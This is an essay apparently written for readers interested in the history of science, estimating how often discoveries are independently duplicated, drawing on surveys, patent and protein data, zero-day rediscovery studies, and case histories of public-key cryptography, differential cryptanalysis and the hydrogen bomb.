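To measure how often discoveries are duplicated, researchers need a set of discoveries chosen without regard to whether they were duplicated. In *How common is independent discovery?*, the economist Clancy reviews five attempts to measure this.

The oldest evidence is a survey that the sociologist Warren Hagstrom ran in the spring of 1966. He asked 1,947 academic mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists whether another researcher had ever published their result first. About 63% said this had happened at least once, and 16% said more than once. Hagstrom also asked how worried they were that it would happen to their current project, and 1.2% answered that it already had. If a typical respondent was halfway through a project, the chance of its happening at some point during the whole project was about 2.5%.

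These answers roughly agree. At 2.5% per project, a scientist would need about 39 projects to have a 63% chance of losing at least one race, which is plausible for a long career. By the same arithmetic, 26% should have lost more than one, but 16% said they had. The survey also relied on scientists' memories and on their own judgment of whether a rival's paper was the same as theirs.

The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein had better data. Structural biologists work out the shapes of proteins and deposit them in the Protein Data Bank, usually in confidence until they publish. The deposits therefore show what each team had finished before it could read the other's paper. Hill and Stein found that 2.9% of proteins from 1999 to 2017 involved more than one team. Their data are close to a census of the field's results and don't depend on anyone's memory. But they counted closely related proteins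 as the same, and determining the structure of a known protein is an unusually well-defined task because rivals can name the target before they start, which they often can't do with a new idea.

Painter and colleagues studied evolutionary medicine, which applies evolutionary theory to disease. They searched papers from 2007 to 2011 for technical words that were new to the field and that later papers kept using. Of 3,488 such words, 197 (5.6%) first appeared in more than one paper in the same year. Clancy thinks the true rate of independent discovery is nearer 2–3%, because the count includes authors who used a new word in two of their own papers. Two authors can also borrow the same term for different purposes, so a shared new word is only weak evidence of a shared discovery.

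Michaël Bikard looked for "idea twins", pairs of papers that later authors regularly cite together inside the same brackets. He found 10,927 pairs in PubMed, a database of 29.3 million biomedical papers. Dividing the first number by the second gives about 0.04%, but this is nearly meaningless as a rate, because a pair could qualify only if both papers had at least five citations and at least three papers citing both were available in full. Nobody has reported how many papers met these conditions. Clancy argues that the rate must be well below 3% if at least one paper in a hundred met them, but that threshold is slightly too low, since one in a hundred would give 3.7%. Bikard's twins are useful for comparing how different people handle the same idea, but they don't show how often researchers duplicate a discovery.

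The lowest estimate comes from patents. Until 2013 the United States awarded a patent to whoever invented something first, not whoever applied first. When two applicants claimed substantially the same invention, the Patent Office decided between them in a case called an interference. Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds collected all 1,329 interference decisions from 1998 to 2014. Clancy divides this number by roughly 6.3 million successful applications and gets 0.02%.

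That is less than a hundredth of the protein figure, and I doubt that differences in how inventors work explain most of the gap. An interference requires an examiner to notice the overlap and two parties willing to contest it, and an inventor who finds an existing patent will often give up before applying. Clancy offers another estimate that includes some of the missing cases. Over roughly a decade, examiners cited about 14% of a large sample of patents when they rejected a later application as not new. At most 57% of these rejections were serious enough to defeat the application, so at most 8% of patents had a true duplicate in ten years, or about 0.8% a year. He puts little weight on this number because it includes people who copied a patent and hoped the examiner wouldn't notice. But it is about forty times the interference figure for the same patent system.

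All these rates are far below what Price's model implies. With an average of one discoverer per idea, 42% of the ideas that anyone finds should have more than one discoverer, not 3%. Publication explains part of the gap because it ends the race to make a discovery. Merton's list includes rediscoveries made decades later, while the protein data include only teams that were working at nearly the same time.

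### From a rate to a waiting time

Clancy suggests a rough way to convert such a rate into a waiting time. Suppose a share s of projects lose out to an independent rival during a period of w years. If the risk is steady, the yearly rediscovery chance p is

p = 1 − (1 − s)^(1/w)

and the chance that nobody else makes the discovery within t years is (1 − p)ᵗ.

If a one-year project has a 2–3% chance of being beaten to its result, others have a 2–3% chance of finding that result during the year. If the project's owner abandons it and that yearly chance stays the same, the chance that nobody finds the result within 20 years is 54–67%. The next table gives the same calculation for other yearly chances.

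| Yearly rediscovery chance | Nobody repeats it in 2 years | Nobody repeats it in 20 years | Even odds of a repeat after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98% | 82% | 69 years |
| 2% | 96% | 67% | 34 years |
| 3% | 94% | 54% | 23 years |
| 6% | 88% | 29% | 11 years |
| 10% | 81% | 12% | 7 years |
| 20% | 64% | 1% | 3 years |

This estimate depends heavily on w, which is hard to measure. If the 2–3% risk applies to a two-year project, the chance that nobody repeats the result in 20 years rises to 74–82%. But w should be the time during which a second team could finish and still count as independent, which may be much shorter than the project. If it is three months, a 3% share means a yearly chance of about 11%, and the chance that nobody repeats the result in 20 years falls to about 9%. The same published rate could therefore mean that a secret will probably last for decades or that it probably won't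 last ten years.

The formula also assumes that the risk stays constant. A missed discovery may become easier to see as neighbouring results accumulate, or the field may move on, so that fewer people come near it. Whitty mentions a case from algebra in which the risk doesn't look steady. In 1987 Peter Kleidman published a 70-page classification that mathematicians could use to prove a basic fact about Moufang loops, which are systems with a slightly weakened form of multiplication. Three independent proofs appeared around 2003, all relying on Kleidman's classification.

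An average rediscovery rate can also mislead, because some ideas are much harder to find than others. If nine ideas in ten have a 1% yearly chance of rediscovery and the tenth has a 20% chance, the average is 2.9%. At that rate, an idea would have about a 55% chance of lasting 20 years, but 74% of these ideas would last that long, nearly all of them from the harder group. After ten years, the average yearly chance among the ideas not yet rediscovered would have fallen to about 1.2%, because rivals would already have found most of the easy ones. A secret that has lasted ten years is thus likely to be one of the harder ones to find, and its owner can reasonably expect it to last longer than a new secret of unknown difficulty.

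### Why promising ideas attract more rivals

Important ideas are probably among those rediscovered quickly, since people look for what they expect to be valuable. Hill and Stein tested this with proteins. They predicted how many citations each protein's structure would receive, using only what scientists could have known before they began, such as how much others had written about the protein and whether it occurs in humans. Proteins with higher predicted citations attracted more teams. The most popular group of proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group.

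Using predictions avoids the problem that duplication may itself raise citation counts. Duplication may partly explain why papers on duplicated proteins received 26 citations over five years, against 17 for the rest. Merton pointed out that a discovery made several times is more likely to be noticed and absorbed into a science, which would also explain why lists of famous discoveries contain so many multiples. Hagstrom's more highly cited respondents were more likely to have lost a race, and more valuable patents were more likely to block a later application, but both patterns could have other causes. The protein predictions are the strongest evidence that expected importance attracts rivals.

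Nobody has measured the yearly chance that someone else will rediscover an important idea. Clancy uses 10% as an illustration, which gives an idea only a 12% chance of going 20 years without a second discoverer. He concludes that central scientific knowledge is well protected against the loss of any one discoverer, but that minor findings are not. That seems broadly right, but it depends on the 10% he assumed.

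Researchers pursue an idea for the value they expect it to have, which can differ from the value it turns out to have. Whitty's example is the O'Nan–Scott theorem, which sorts certain systems of symmetries into types. Michael O'Nan and Leonard Scott proved it independently in 1979, and mathematicians then realised that Camille Jordan had put most of it in a book of 1870. It was probably neglected for a century because it had little use until algebraists were close to classifying the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, around the time O'Nan and Scott proved it.

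An advance that makes a problem look solvable can attract rivals in the same way. In 2013 Yitang Zhang and James Maynard made independent advances on the spacing of prime numbers, using a breakthrough that Daniel Goldston, János Pintz and Cem Yıldırım had made in 2005. Whitty calls the 2005 breakthrough an "unlocking idea". He also suggests that a proof needing very elaborate machinery can have the opposite effect, because the few people who can use the machinery tend to know one another and divide up the work. An important problem may then have only one group working on it. Most measures of importance would not show this, because they reflect how many people want the answer rather than how many could find it.

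### Communities cut off from each other

Wars and closed borders are closer to an experiment on secrecy than ordinary science is, because researchers on one side can't simply read the other side's findings.

Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, whose work Clancy summarises, found that during the First World War journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late and the share of citations to the other side's papers fell by 85%. They compared the titles of papers, translated into English, to see whether scientists on the two sides kept working on the same subjects. Before 1914 an American paper was about as similar to its nearest German counterparts as to its nearest American ones. The similarity between the two sides' papers then fell steadily throughout the war. It stopped falling when the journals began arriving again, but it did not fully recover.

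The two sides in the war stopped producing much the same work after 1914, as they should have continued to do if discoveries arose mainly from what everyone already knew. This suggests that scientists need to keep sharing new knowledge to stay on the same problems. However, the comparison covers the subjects they worked on, not the discoveries they made. Governments on both sides had also put scientists to work on the war, so the loss of contact can't be the only cause.

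George Borjas and Kirk Doran studied how the Soviet Union's collapse affected American mathematics. Andrey Kolmogorov had built a school in Moscow that worked on probability and related subjects for four decades, and his student Vladimir Arnold opened up a new branch of geometry. During the Cold War, American mathematicians did much less in these areas than expected for a profession of their size. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis told the New York Times in 1990 that one problem had stumped him for 20 years. He had asked everyone in America who might know the answer, then found that Soviet mathematicians had worked extensively on such problems.

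After the Soviet Union collapsed, American mathematicians cited Soviet papers much more often. But the total number of papers the Americans published, and of citations to those papers, hardly changed. Both should have changed if the Soviets had been hoarding a large stock of important results. The best ideas may have crossed the border anyway, or Americans may have found them independently. Clancy points out that nobody has taken the hundred most cited Soviet results that didn't cross the border and checked how many Americans had also found. Such a count would be better evidence of how often discoveries are duplicated than anecdotes are.

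Some discoveries were made independently in both East and West. In 1971 Stephen Cook in Toronto proved that a large family of puzzle-like problems would all have fast solutions if one logic problem did. Whitty reports that Leonid Levin, a recent graduate in Moscow, found a roughly equivalent theorem at about the same time. In a 1954 RAND report, Lester Ford and Delbert Fulkerson showed that the most one can send through a network equals the capacity of its tightest bottleneck. Anton Kotzig proved a restricted version in his doctoral thesis in Bratislava in 1956. Both problems were central to subjects that East and West were developing for practical reasons, while Kolmogorov's specialities depended more on one school. Isolation seems to have preserved Soviet leads mainly in subjects that few Americans were working on, but the examples are too few to quantify this.

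### Undisclosed software flaws

The best data on how often secret discoveries are duplicated comes from software security. Programs contain flaws that attackers can use to break in. A spy agency or criminal group that finds one may keep it secret, because the flaw usually loses its value once the software's maker learns of it and fixes it. A flaw that the maker doesn't know about is called a zero-day.

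*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND study by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart (2017), used data on 207 zero-day exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws not yet publicly known. A private group had collected the exploits between 2002 and 2016. Ablon and Bogart checked which of the flaws had since become public through other people's work. After a year, other people had found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in a typical stockpile.

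In *Taking Stock* (2017), Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris arrived at a figure about three times as high. They estimated that 15–20% of software flaws have at least two independent discoverers within a year. They examined more than 4,300 flaws that researchers had reported in widely used software, including the Chrome and Firefox browsers and the Android phone system, and looked for ones that several people had reported.

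At 5.7% a year, a secret flaw has even odds of lasting about twelve years. At 15–20%, it is three or four. The estimates differ largely because the two teams studied different flaws and had different ways of detecting a second discovery:

- Ablon and Bogart began with flaws that their finders had kept private. They could see a second discovery only if it became public, so a foreign agency that found the same flaw and also kept quiet would not show up. Their figure is therefore probably too low as an estimate of all rediscovery.
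- Herr, Schneier and Morris began with flaws that somebody had already reported to the makers. Flaws that people report tend to be the easier ones to find, in popular products that many researchers examine with similar tools, often for a cash reward. Their figure is probably too high for a flaw picked at random from a secret stockpile.

Neither team made an obvious mistake. An owner whose flaw is in a popular browser should lean towards the higher figure, and one whose flaw is in a program that few people study should lean towards the lower.

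Both studies count only rediscoveries of the same flaw, but a rival intelligence agency could get into the same computer through a different one. Exclusive access to a computer would therefore often end sooner than either estimate suggests. However, a rival's use of a different flaw doesn't reveal the first, so the original owner can keep using it and may never learn that others have got in.

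## Public-key cryptography: found in secret, then found again in the open

Between 1969 and 1974, three employees of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, worked out how two people who have never met can exchange secret messages over a line that others are tapping. The agency didn't disclose this until 1997. By then American academics had long since found the same methods, which underlie most of the security on the internet. GCHQ's papers survive and nearly everyone involved has left an account, so we can date the rediscoveries closely, in some cases to the month.

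### Sending a secret without sharing one first

In an ordinary cipher the sender and receiver use the same secret key, so both must get the key before they can talk. In a network where any two members may want to talk in private, each pair needs its own key. Whitfield Diffie, one of the American discoverers, wrote in *The First Ten Years of Public-Key Cryptography* (1988) that a hundred members would need about five thousand keys and a thousand members about half a million.

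Public-key cryptography removes the problem by giving each receiver two keys, one to publish and one to keep. The best-known method is RSA, named after Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). With very small numbers, the receiver does the following:

1. She picks two prime numbers, 3 and 11, and multiplies them to get n = 33.
2. She subtracts one from each prime and multiplies the results: 2 × 10 = 20.
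3. She picks a public exponent, 3, and finds a private exponent, 7, such that 3 × 7 = 21 is one more than a multiple of 20.
4. She publishes 33 and 3 and tells nobody the 7.

To send her the message 4, anyone can calculate 4³ = 64, divide by 33 and send the remainder, 31. She raises 31 to the power of 7 and again takes the remainder on dividing by 33. Since 31 is two less than 33, she can use −2 in its place and get the same remainder. That gives (−2)⁷ = −128, and adding four times 33 recovers the message, 4.

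An eavesdropper sees 33, 3 and 31. He could work out the private exponent from the 20, but to find the 20 he has to factor 33 into 3 and 11. This is easy here, but nobody has published a fast way for an ordinary computer to do it when the two primes have hundreds of digits.

Another method, key exchange, gives two parties the same secret number rather than sending a message. They can then use that number as the key to an ordinary cipher. Suppose Alice and Bob agree in public on the prime 11 and the base 2. Alice secretly picks 3 and sends 2³ = 8. Bob secretly picks 4 and sends 5, the remainder when 2⁴ = 16 is divided by 11. Alice then cubes Bob's 5, and Bob raises Alice's 8 to the fourth power. Both divide by 11 and get a remainder of 4, which is their shared number. When the numbers are large, an eavesdropper who sees only what was agreed and sent in public has no known fast way to find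 the shared number.

### Ellis, Cocks and Williamson

James Ellis, a GCHQ cryptographer, recalled in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that everyone thought it obvious that secure communication needed some secret that the receiver had and the eavesdropper lacked. He changed his mind after reading a Bell Telephone report of October 1944, whose unnamed author suggested that the person receiving a call should add noise to the line. An eavesdropper would hear only noise, but the receiver could subtract it because he had made it. This worked without the two sides sharing anything in advance because the receiver took part in hiding the message.

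Ellis then wondered, in bed one night, whether an ordinary written message could work the same way, and proved within minutes that it could. In his proof, the receiver looks up a random number in an enormous public table and sends the result to the sender. The sender looks up that result together with his message in a second table, and sends back what he finds. A third table turns this reply back into the message, but only for someone who knows the original random number. If the tables are big and irregular enough, nobody else can work backwards to that number.

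Ellis circulated the proof within GCHQ in January 1970, but it was no use in practice. *The Growth and Development of Public Key Cryptography* (Cocks, 2008) notes that even the smallest table would have had 2¹⁰⁰ entries. To make the idea practical, someone had to find a formula that behaved like the tables. Ellis left this to others because his number theory was weak. Mathematicians and engineers at GCHQ studied the problem several times between 1970 and 1973 without solving it.

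Clifford Cocks solved the problem overnight. He had given up a doctorate in number theory at Oxford and had been at GCHQ for about six weeks. In Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*, he partly credits his mentor, Nick Patterson, who had described it to him in mathematical terms. He also thinks it helped that he didn't realise how many people had already failed.

On 20 November, Cocks (1973) described a restricted form of RSA in *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'*, in which the public exponent is always n. With n = 33 the restriction happens to make no difference, because raising any whole number to the 33rd power leaves the same remainder as cubing it when divided by 33, so 4 still becomes 31.

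Two months later, his colleague Malcolm Williamson proposed another scheme in *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* (21 January 1974). It resembles posting a box with two padlocks. The sender locks the box and posts it, and the receiver adds his own lock and returns it. The sender then removes the first lock and posts the box again, and the receiver removes the remaining lock. Williamson later simplified this into key exchange. Cocks dates the simpler idea to autumn 1974, but Williamson didn't write it up until August 1976.

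### Merkle, Diffie and Hellman, and RSA

In the autumn of 1974, Ralph Merkle, a Berkeley undergraduate with no background in cryptography, took a course on computer security. Merkle (2002) recalls in *Secure Communications over Insecure Channels (1974)* that he wondered how to make a computer secure again after an intruder had learned everything on it, and found an answer within a few days.

In Merkle's method, Alice sends Bob a million encrypted puzzles, each with a different key inside. Bob picks one, solves it by trial and error and uses its key to encrypt a test message, which lets Alice work out which puzzle he chose. An eavesdropper can't work this out and has to solve half the puzzles on average. Diffie estimated that the method would take Alice and Bob a few minutes and an eavesdropper with similar equipment about a year.

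Merkle's teacher didn't understand the proposal and told him to work on data compression, so he dropped the course. In October 1975 a journal rejected his paper as "not in the mainstream of present cryptography thinking", and it didn't come out until 1978.

Diffie, then at Stanford, had the more general idea in May 1975. He wanted a digital signature that anyone could check but only one person could produce. This required a function that everybody could run forwards and only its owner could run backwards. He soon saw that the same function would let anybody send the owner a secret. He and Martin Hellman wrote up the concept that December without a workable example of such a function, and sent copies to other researchers. One reached Merkle in February 1976, and he contacted them.

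Hellman found key exchange early one morning in May 1976. *New Directions in Cryptography* (Diffie and Hellman, 1976) reached the journal on 3 June and appeared in November. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman saw the paper that autumn and spent several months looking for the function it lacked, with Rivest proposing schemes and Adleman attacking them. Diffie dates their success to May 1977, which is slightly too late, since Ellis cites an MIT memo on the method dated 4 April.

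### A lead that shrank

| Idea | At GCHQ | In the open | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy is possible without a shared key | Ellis, by January 1970 | Merkle, autumn 1974 | Nearly 5 years |
| Encryption that relies on factoring | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 | 3 years 4 months |
| Key exchange | Williamson, autumn 1974 from memory, August 1976 on paper | Hellman, May 1976 | About 1½ years from memory; on paper, Hellman was first by 3 months |
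| Digital signatures | No sign of an earlier discovery | Diffie, spring 1975 | None |

The figure for key exchange is the least certain. Williamson wrote *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption* (1976) two months after Diffie and Hellman submitted their paper, when they were already sending out copies. He doesn't cite them, and he introduces the note as a "much-delayed response" to calculations about the cost of his earlier scheme. Ellis also wrote that Williamson had thought of the idea much earlier. But Ellis and Cocks were Williamson's colleagues, writing from memory, so their dates are weaker evidence than a dated note.

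The first gap might have been longer. A director of the US National Security Agency (NSA) claimed that his agency had discovered two-key cryptography a decade before the academics, which would mean that Ellis rediscovered it too. Diffie points out that nobody ever offered public evidence for the claim.

All these gaps are short by the standard of ordinary research. At a yearly rediscovery chance of 2–3%, an idea has a 10–14% chance of being found again within five years. The gaps also shrank from one idea to the next, and the outsiders reached signatures first. Cocks recalls that the outsiders' paper of December 1975 showed Ellis how to solve the authentication problem, which is how to be sure who is at the other end of the line.

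GCHQ took nearly four years to get from Ellis's proof to a working scheme, while the outsiders took less than two to get from Diffie's idea to RSA. One likely reason is that Diffie and Hellman made the problem public, so it soon reached people with the right skills, whereas GCHQ had to wait for such a person to join. A leader that protects a discovery through secrecy may lose some of its lead on the next one if people who could solve the remaining problem never hear of it.

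### Could the outsiders have had a hint?

Information about Cocks's scheme could have leaked to Diffie, because GCHQ shared it with allied intelligence agencies and Diffie had travelled the United States asking researchers about cryptography. Tom Rocks Maths' *Discovery of Public Key Cryptography with Whitfield Diffie* (2021) mentions people at Harvard, MIT, IBM and the NSA among those he visited. NSA's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* describes the British work as unknown to Diffie and Hellman at the time, although the agency would be unlikely to disclose a leak of its own.

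The outsiders' own writing is better evidence against a leak. Diffie and Hellman circulated the concept two years after Cocks had a working scheme, but they didn't have one. In their 1976 paper they still called building a public-key system a "largely open" problem. Merkle's puzzles were much clumsier than anything at GCHQ. Diffie also started from signatures, which Ellis had not solved. A leak with any technical content would have saved them a lot of trouble. A vague rumour that public-key cryptography existed is harder to rule out, but it isn't needed to explain what happened in any of the accounts.

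The outsiders could also find the functions they needed without a leak. Roger Needham at Cambridge had already protected computer passwords with functions that are easy to calculate and hard to reverse. At Stanford, two people suggested other such functions to Diffie and Hellman. John Gill suggested exponentiation, which is behind key exchange, and Donald Knuth suggested multiplying two primes, which is behind RSA. Diffie accepts GCHQ's claim to have invented the methods in parallel, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*.

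Very few people were looking for public-key cryptography. According to Communications of the ACM's *Q&A* with Diffie and Hellman, colleagues warned both men off cryptography because the US government dominated it. Merkle had nobody to discuss his idea with. The rediscoveries therefore don't fit the simple rule that gaps are short when many people are searching. A shared new input may explain them better, as it did when several astronomers got telescopes in 1609. Shared computers and the networks that joined them had created a need for privacy outside governments, and both Merkle and Diffie came to the problem from computer security.

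### Why GCHQ made little use of its lead

GCHQ considered the methods seriously and decided they cost too much. Chalkdust reports that Ellis had hoped to save money on distributing keys, but that the new ciphers would have needed special hardware and still been slow. Diffie doubts that saving money on key distribution was the original motive. In SC Magazine's *Crypto man*, he says Ellis's 1970 paper shows no sign of key management.

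Williamson estimated that a minicomputer would take about five minutes to produce 1,600 bits of key. He admitted that he had "come to doubt the whole theory", because he had no proof that an eavesdropper couldn't break it. Others at GCHQ worried about authentication.

Ellis later told Diffie that "you people made much more of it than we did", quoted in Asecuritysite's *So who invented public key encryption?* (2019). Schneier judged in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* (1998) that GCHQ had never understood the significance of its discovery. That seems a little harsh. Cocks says he didn't foresee where the technology would go, but he thinks the agency was right about the cost at the time, and he dates the first commercial products to about 1985. By then RSA had been public for eight years. Even if GCHQ had foreseen how important its methods would become, it would have lost exclusive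 possession of them before the hardware was ready. An AI laboratory would be in the same position if it found an insight that needed far more computing power than it could buy.

### Differential cryptanalysis

Another cryptographic secret from the 1970s lasted much longer. The Data Encryption Standard (DES) is a cipher that IBM designed around 1974 and the US government adopted in 1977. It scrambles a message of 64 bits (zeros and ones) in sixteen rounds. Each round mixes in part of a secret key and passes the result through eight small tables called S-boxes.

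Differential cryptanalysis is a way to find an encryption key by encrypting pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way. DES mixes in key bits by comparing them with message bits, writing 0 where the two agree and 1 where they differ. Take the messages 1011 and 0110 and the key 1100. The mixed results are 0111 and 1010. Comparing these in the same way gives 1101, the same result as comparing the two original messages. The key doesn't affect the difference, so an attacker can follow the difference without knowing the key.

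The S-boxes then change this difference, but some output differences are more likely than others. *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994), a paper by one of the IBM designers, gives an example in which one input difference can lead to only eight of the sixteen possible output differences, and one of these occurs for eight of the 32 possible pairs. The attacker chains likely differences together across the rounds and encrypts huge numbers of pairs. When a pair comes out with the predicted difference, it probably followed the predicted path, and the attacker can deduce some bits of the key.

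Coppersmith disclosed that the IBM team had known the technique, which they called the "T attack", by 1974 and had designed DES to resist it. One design rule was that no output difference could occur for more than eight of the 32 pairs. IBM kept the technique secret after talks with the NSA, because it worked against many ciphers and the United States would have lost an advantage over other countries by publishing it.

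Outsiders began to find differential cryptanalysis in 1988, when Bert den Boer used some of its ideas against FEAL, a four-round cipher from the Japanese telephone company NTT. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, the S in RSA, were also working on it by then. In 1989 Shamir demonstrated an attack on DES reduced to eight rounds, without explaining how it worked. Sean Murphy published the method in 1990, and several papers by Biham and Shamir soon followed.

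The rediscovery gap was therefore about fourteen years, or sixteen if measured to full publication, compared with one and a half to five years for the ideas from GCHQ. It would be longer if the NSA had the technique before IBM. A foreign agency may have found any of these secrets earlier and said nothing, as with undisclosed software flaws.

### Why this secret lasted longer

A shortage of researchers is not a convincing explanation. Coppersmith writes that many cryptanalysts had looked for shortcuts against DES since 1977, whereas only a handful of people had been working on public-key cryptography when they discovered it. Nobody knows, however, how many of the DES researchers tried anything like the right approach.

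Missing prerequisites don't explain much either. The mathematics is mostly comparing and counting, and IBM did the work with the computers of 1974. Universities had computers long before 1988, though cheaper machines must have helped the outsiders to experiment. *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* describes an attack that breaks a version of DES reduced to eight rounds in a few minutes on a personal computer.

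The goal was also clear, since everyone in the field knew that breaking DES would make them famous, but they couldn't easily tell whether they were getting closer. IBM had chosen the S-boxes so that the telltale differences would fade over the sixteen rounds. Even with the finished technique, an attacker needs the owner of the key to encrypt about 2⁴⁷ chosen messages, which Coppersmith considers infeasible. Someone who tried a crude form of the idea on full DES in 1980 would probably have found nothing and moved on. The early successes came against FEAL and against DES with fewer rounds. By contrast, Hellman could explain key exchange to Diffie in one telephone call, and both saw at once that it worked.

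If that is right, IBM hid the technique partly by making it hard to discover from DES, the most studied cipher in the world. IBM still gave outsiders a clue by publishing all of DES except the reasons for its design. Many people concluded that there was something to hide, but they suspected a deliberate weakness that would let the government read messages, when the secret was a defence against an attack. Some researchers worked out several of the design rules by studying the S-boxes, but outsiders did not discover the attack those rules were meant to stop until the end of the 1980s. A rival who can inspect every part of a finished product may therefore learn what its makers did without discovering why.

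## The hydrogen bomb: five states reach a two-stage design

Unlike the outsiders who caught up with GCHQ in the 1970s, the states that followed the United States to the hydrogen bomb knew that somebody was ahead of them. After the first American test in November 1952, their scientists had good reason to think that such a weapon was possible, but most of them had little idea how it worked. Their programmes are the fullest historical example of how knowing that a problem can be solved helps people solve it.

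An atomic bomb gets its energy from splitting heavy atoms. A hydrogen bomb also joins light ones, which can make it hundreds of times more powerful. The physicist Edward Teller had pursued the idea since 1942, but by the end of 1950 calculations at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, had shown that his approach would not work. Early in 1951 he and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam devised a two-stage weapon. The Soviet Union, Britain, China and France later developed two-stage weapons too.

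### From idea to test

| State | Two-stage idea | First full test | Idea to test | Time after the American idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | March 1951 | 1 November 1952 | 20 months | |
| Soviet Union | January 1954 | 22 November 1955 | 22 months | Under 3 years |
| Britain | After November 1955, by one account | November 1957 | At most 2 years | Over 4½ years |
| China | November 1965 | 17 June 1967 | 19 months | Nearly 15 years |
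| France | April 1967 | 24 August 1968 | 16 months | 16 years |

The Soviet dates come from *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*, by the historians Wellerstein and Geist (2017). The oldest document in the Soviet archives that describes the idea is from January 1954, so someone may have thought of it a little earlier. The American date is the date of Teller and Ulam's joint report. The British date is the least reliable, because it depends on one physicist's memory of a conversation.

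Some lists give earlier dates for the Soviet and British tests. *The Real Story Behind the Making of the French Hydrogen Bomb* (Billaud and Journé, 2008) counts a Soviet test of August 1953 and a British one of May 1957. The Soviet bomb of 1953 was 20 times as powerful as the one dropped on Nagasaki, but it had a single stage, and its designers struggled to make it much bigger. Britain's first fully successful test came in November 1957.

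Every state went from the idea to a full test in two years or less. The French took 16 months, even though they neglected the idea for the first five months. Each state had already built atomic bombs, so it had much of the equipment and staff it needed. The followers differed far more in how long they took to find the idea than in how long they then took to test it.

### What the followers knew

The Soviet Union learned the most from spies. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, passed on detailed accounts of the American work as it stood in 1946. Most of his information concerned an approach that later failed. Hans Bethe, who had led the wartime laboratory's theoretical division, wrote in a secret 1952 history that a Soviet programme based on Fuchs's information "must have led to the same failure". Hirsch and Mathews obtained part of that history through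 a freedom of information request for *The H-Bomb* (1990).

Teller thought the new idea was closer to the old approach than Bethe said, and pointed out that Fuchs had worked on something that later proved crucial. Neither man was neutral, because Teller's view implied that the colleagues who had opposed his programme had wasted an American lead, while Bethe's implied that they had been sensible to doubt the programme.

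British scientists had worked at Los Alamos too, until the United States stopped sharing nuclear secrets after the war. But the Americans gave Britain samples of fallout from Soviet tests, a source the other followers lacked. Bethe said that British scientists told him in 1960 that they had got the idea from the debris of the Soviet test of November 1955. If so, Britain worked the idea out from another state's bomb rather than discovering it independently. Bethe was recalling this almost thirty years later and got the timing slightly wrong. He thought the British had needed about three years after studying the debris, but the Soviet and British tests were only two years apart.

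China got less help from its allies than it had expected. The Soviet Union agreed in 1957 to supply a model of an atomic bomb, then withdrew the offer in June 1959. According to *The short march to China's hydrogen bomb* (Zhang, 2024), the minister in charge asked the head of the Soviet experts how a hydrogen bomb differed from an atomic one and got no satisfactory answer. The Chinese somehow acquired an incomplete description of the single-stage Soviet bomb, and studied it for about a year before the group's leader decided that it could not lead to a hydrogen bomb.

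Chinese physicists may also have received a misleading hint. Qian Sanqiang, who directed China's Institute of Atomic Energy, met Fuchs in East Germany in July 1959, and Fuchs may have described his thoughts on the hydrogen bomb. One of the first models the Chinese physicists tried resembled the approach that Los Alamos had abandoned, and it failed too.

Members of the Chinese team then borrowed every issue of the New York Times and Pravda since 1945 from the Beijing library. They found one useful sentence, which credited the hydrogen bomb to "Edward Teller's brilliant idea" without explaining the idea. This is about as close as history comes to a team knowing only that something can be done. Zhang relies largely on Chinese memoirs, blogs and official publications, which may understate foreign help. But Bethe, who had seen a great deal of intelligence on other countries' tests, had no explanation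 for China's speed either.

The French started with some advantages over the Americans of the 1940s. Pierre Billaud, a physicist who directed the French weapons design centre at Limeil, recalls that his staff had powerful American computers and knew roughly the size, weight and yield of the American bombs in Europe. From this they could tell that their own designs were far too bulky. But they had no good samples of foreign fallout. Bethe says the French learned less from fallout because they collected it on the ground, and that the Americans gave them no samples.

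### Was the Soviet idea independent?

Historians have not fully settled whether Soviet physicists found the two-stage idea themselves. If they did, the rediscovery gap was under three years. If they took it from the Americans, and the British took it from Soviet test debris, the first independent rediscovery was China's, nearly 15 years after Teller and Ulam.

Hirsch and Mathews argue that the Americans gave the secret away. The fallout from the November 1952 test contained evidence of how the bomb had worked, and Bethe told Hirsch and Mathews that competent Soviet scientists could have interpreted it. He also thought that three years was about the right time for the Soviets to study the debris and build their own bomb. Vannevar Bush, a senior government science adviser, had urged the Secretary of State to postpone the test, partly because he feared it would help the Soviet programme.

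This shows that the Soviets could have learned the idea from fallout, but not that they did. Bethe admitted he couldn't prove they had, and Hirsch and Mathews say the same. The timing is also weaker evidence than it seems. The Soviet memo on the two-stage idea came only 14 months after the American test, and a programme that found the idea independently in that time would have tested its bomb on the same date.

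Other writers suspect that spies helped the Soviet Union. *Tales of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (De Geer, 2018) reports a talk by Vladimir Barkovsky, a former Soviet intelligence chief, at a conference near Moscow in 1996. Barkovsky said he had collected papers from Fuchs in London on 13 March 1948, and he showed sketches from a 1946 patent by Fuchs and the mathematician John von Neumann, which contained one of the main components of the later two-stage design. But nearly six years passed between the London meeting and the Soviet memo. De Geer observes that both sides had all the components for years without putting them together, because Teller was attached to his first approach and the Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov to the single-stage bomb.

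Information may also have travelled the other way. According to De Geer, Arnold Kramish, an American who followed the Soviet programme for his government, gave Ulam intelligence about Soviet experiments shortly before the breakthrough of 1951. Kramish strongly believed that this had prompted Ulam's idea. The account is second-hand and hard to check, but if he was right, even the first discoverers had a hint from their rivals.

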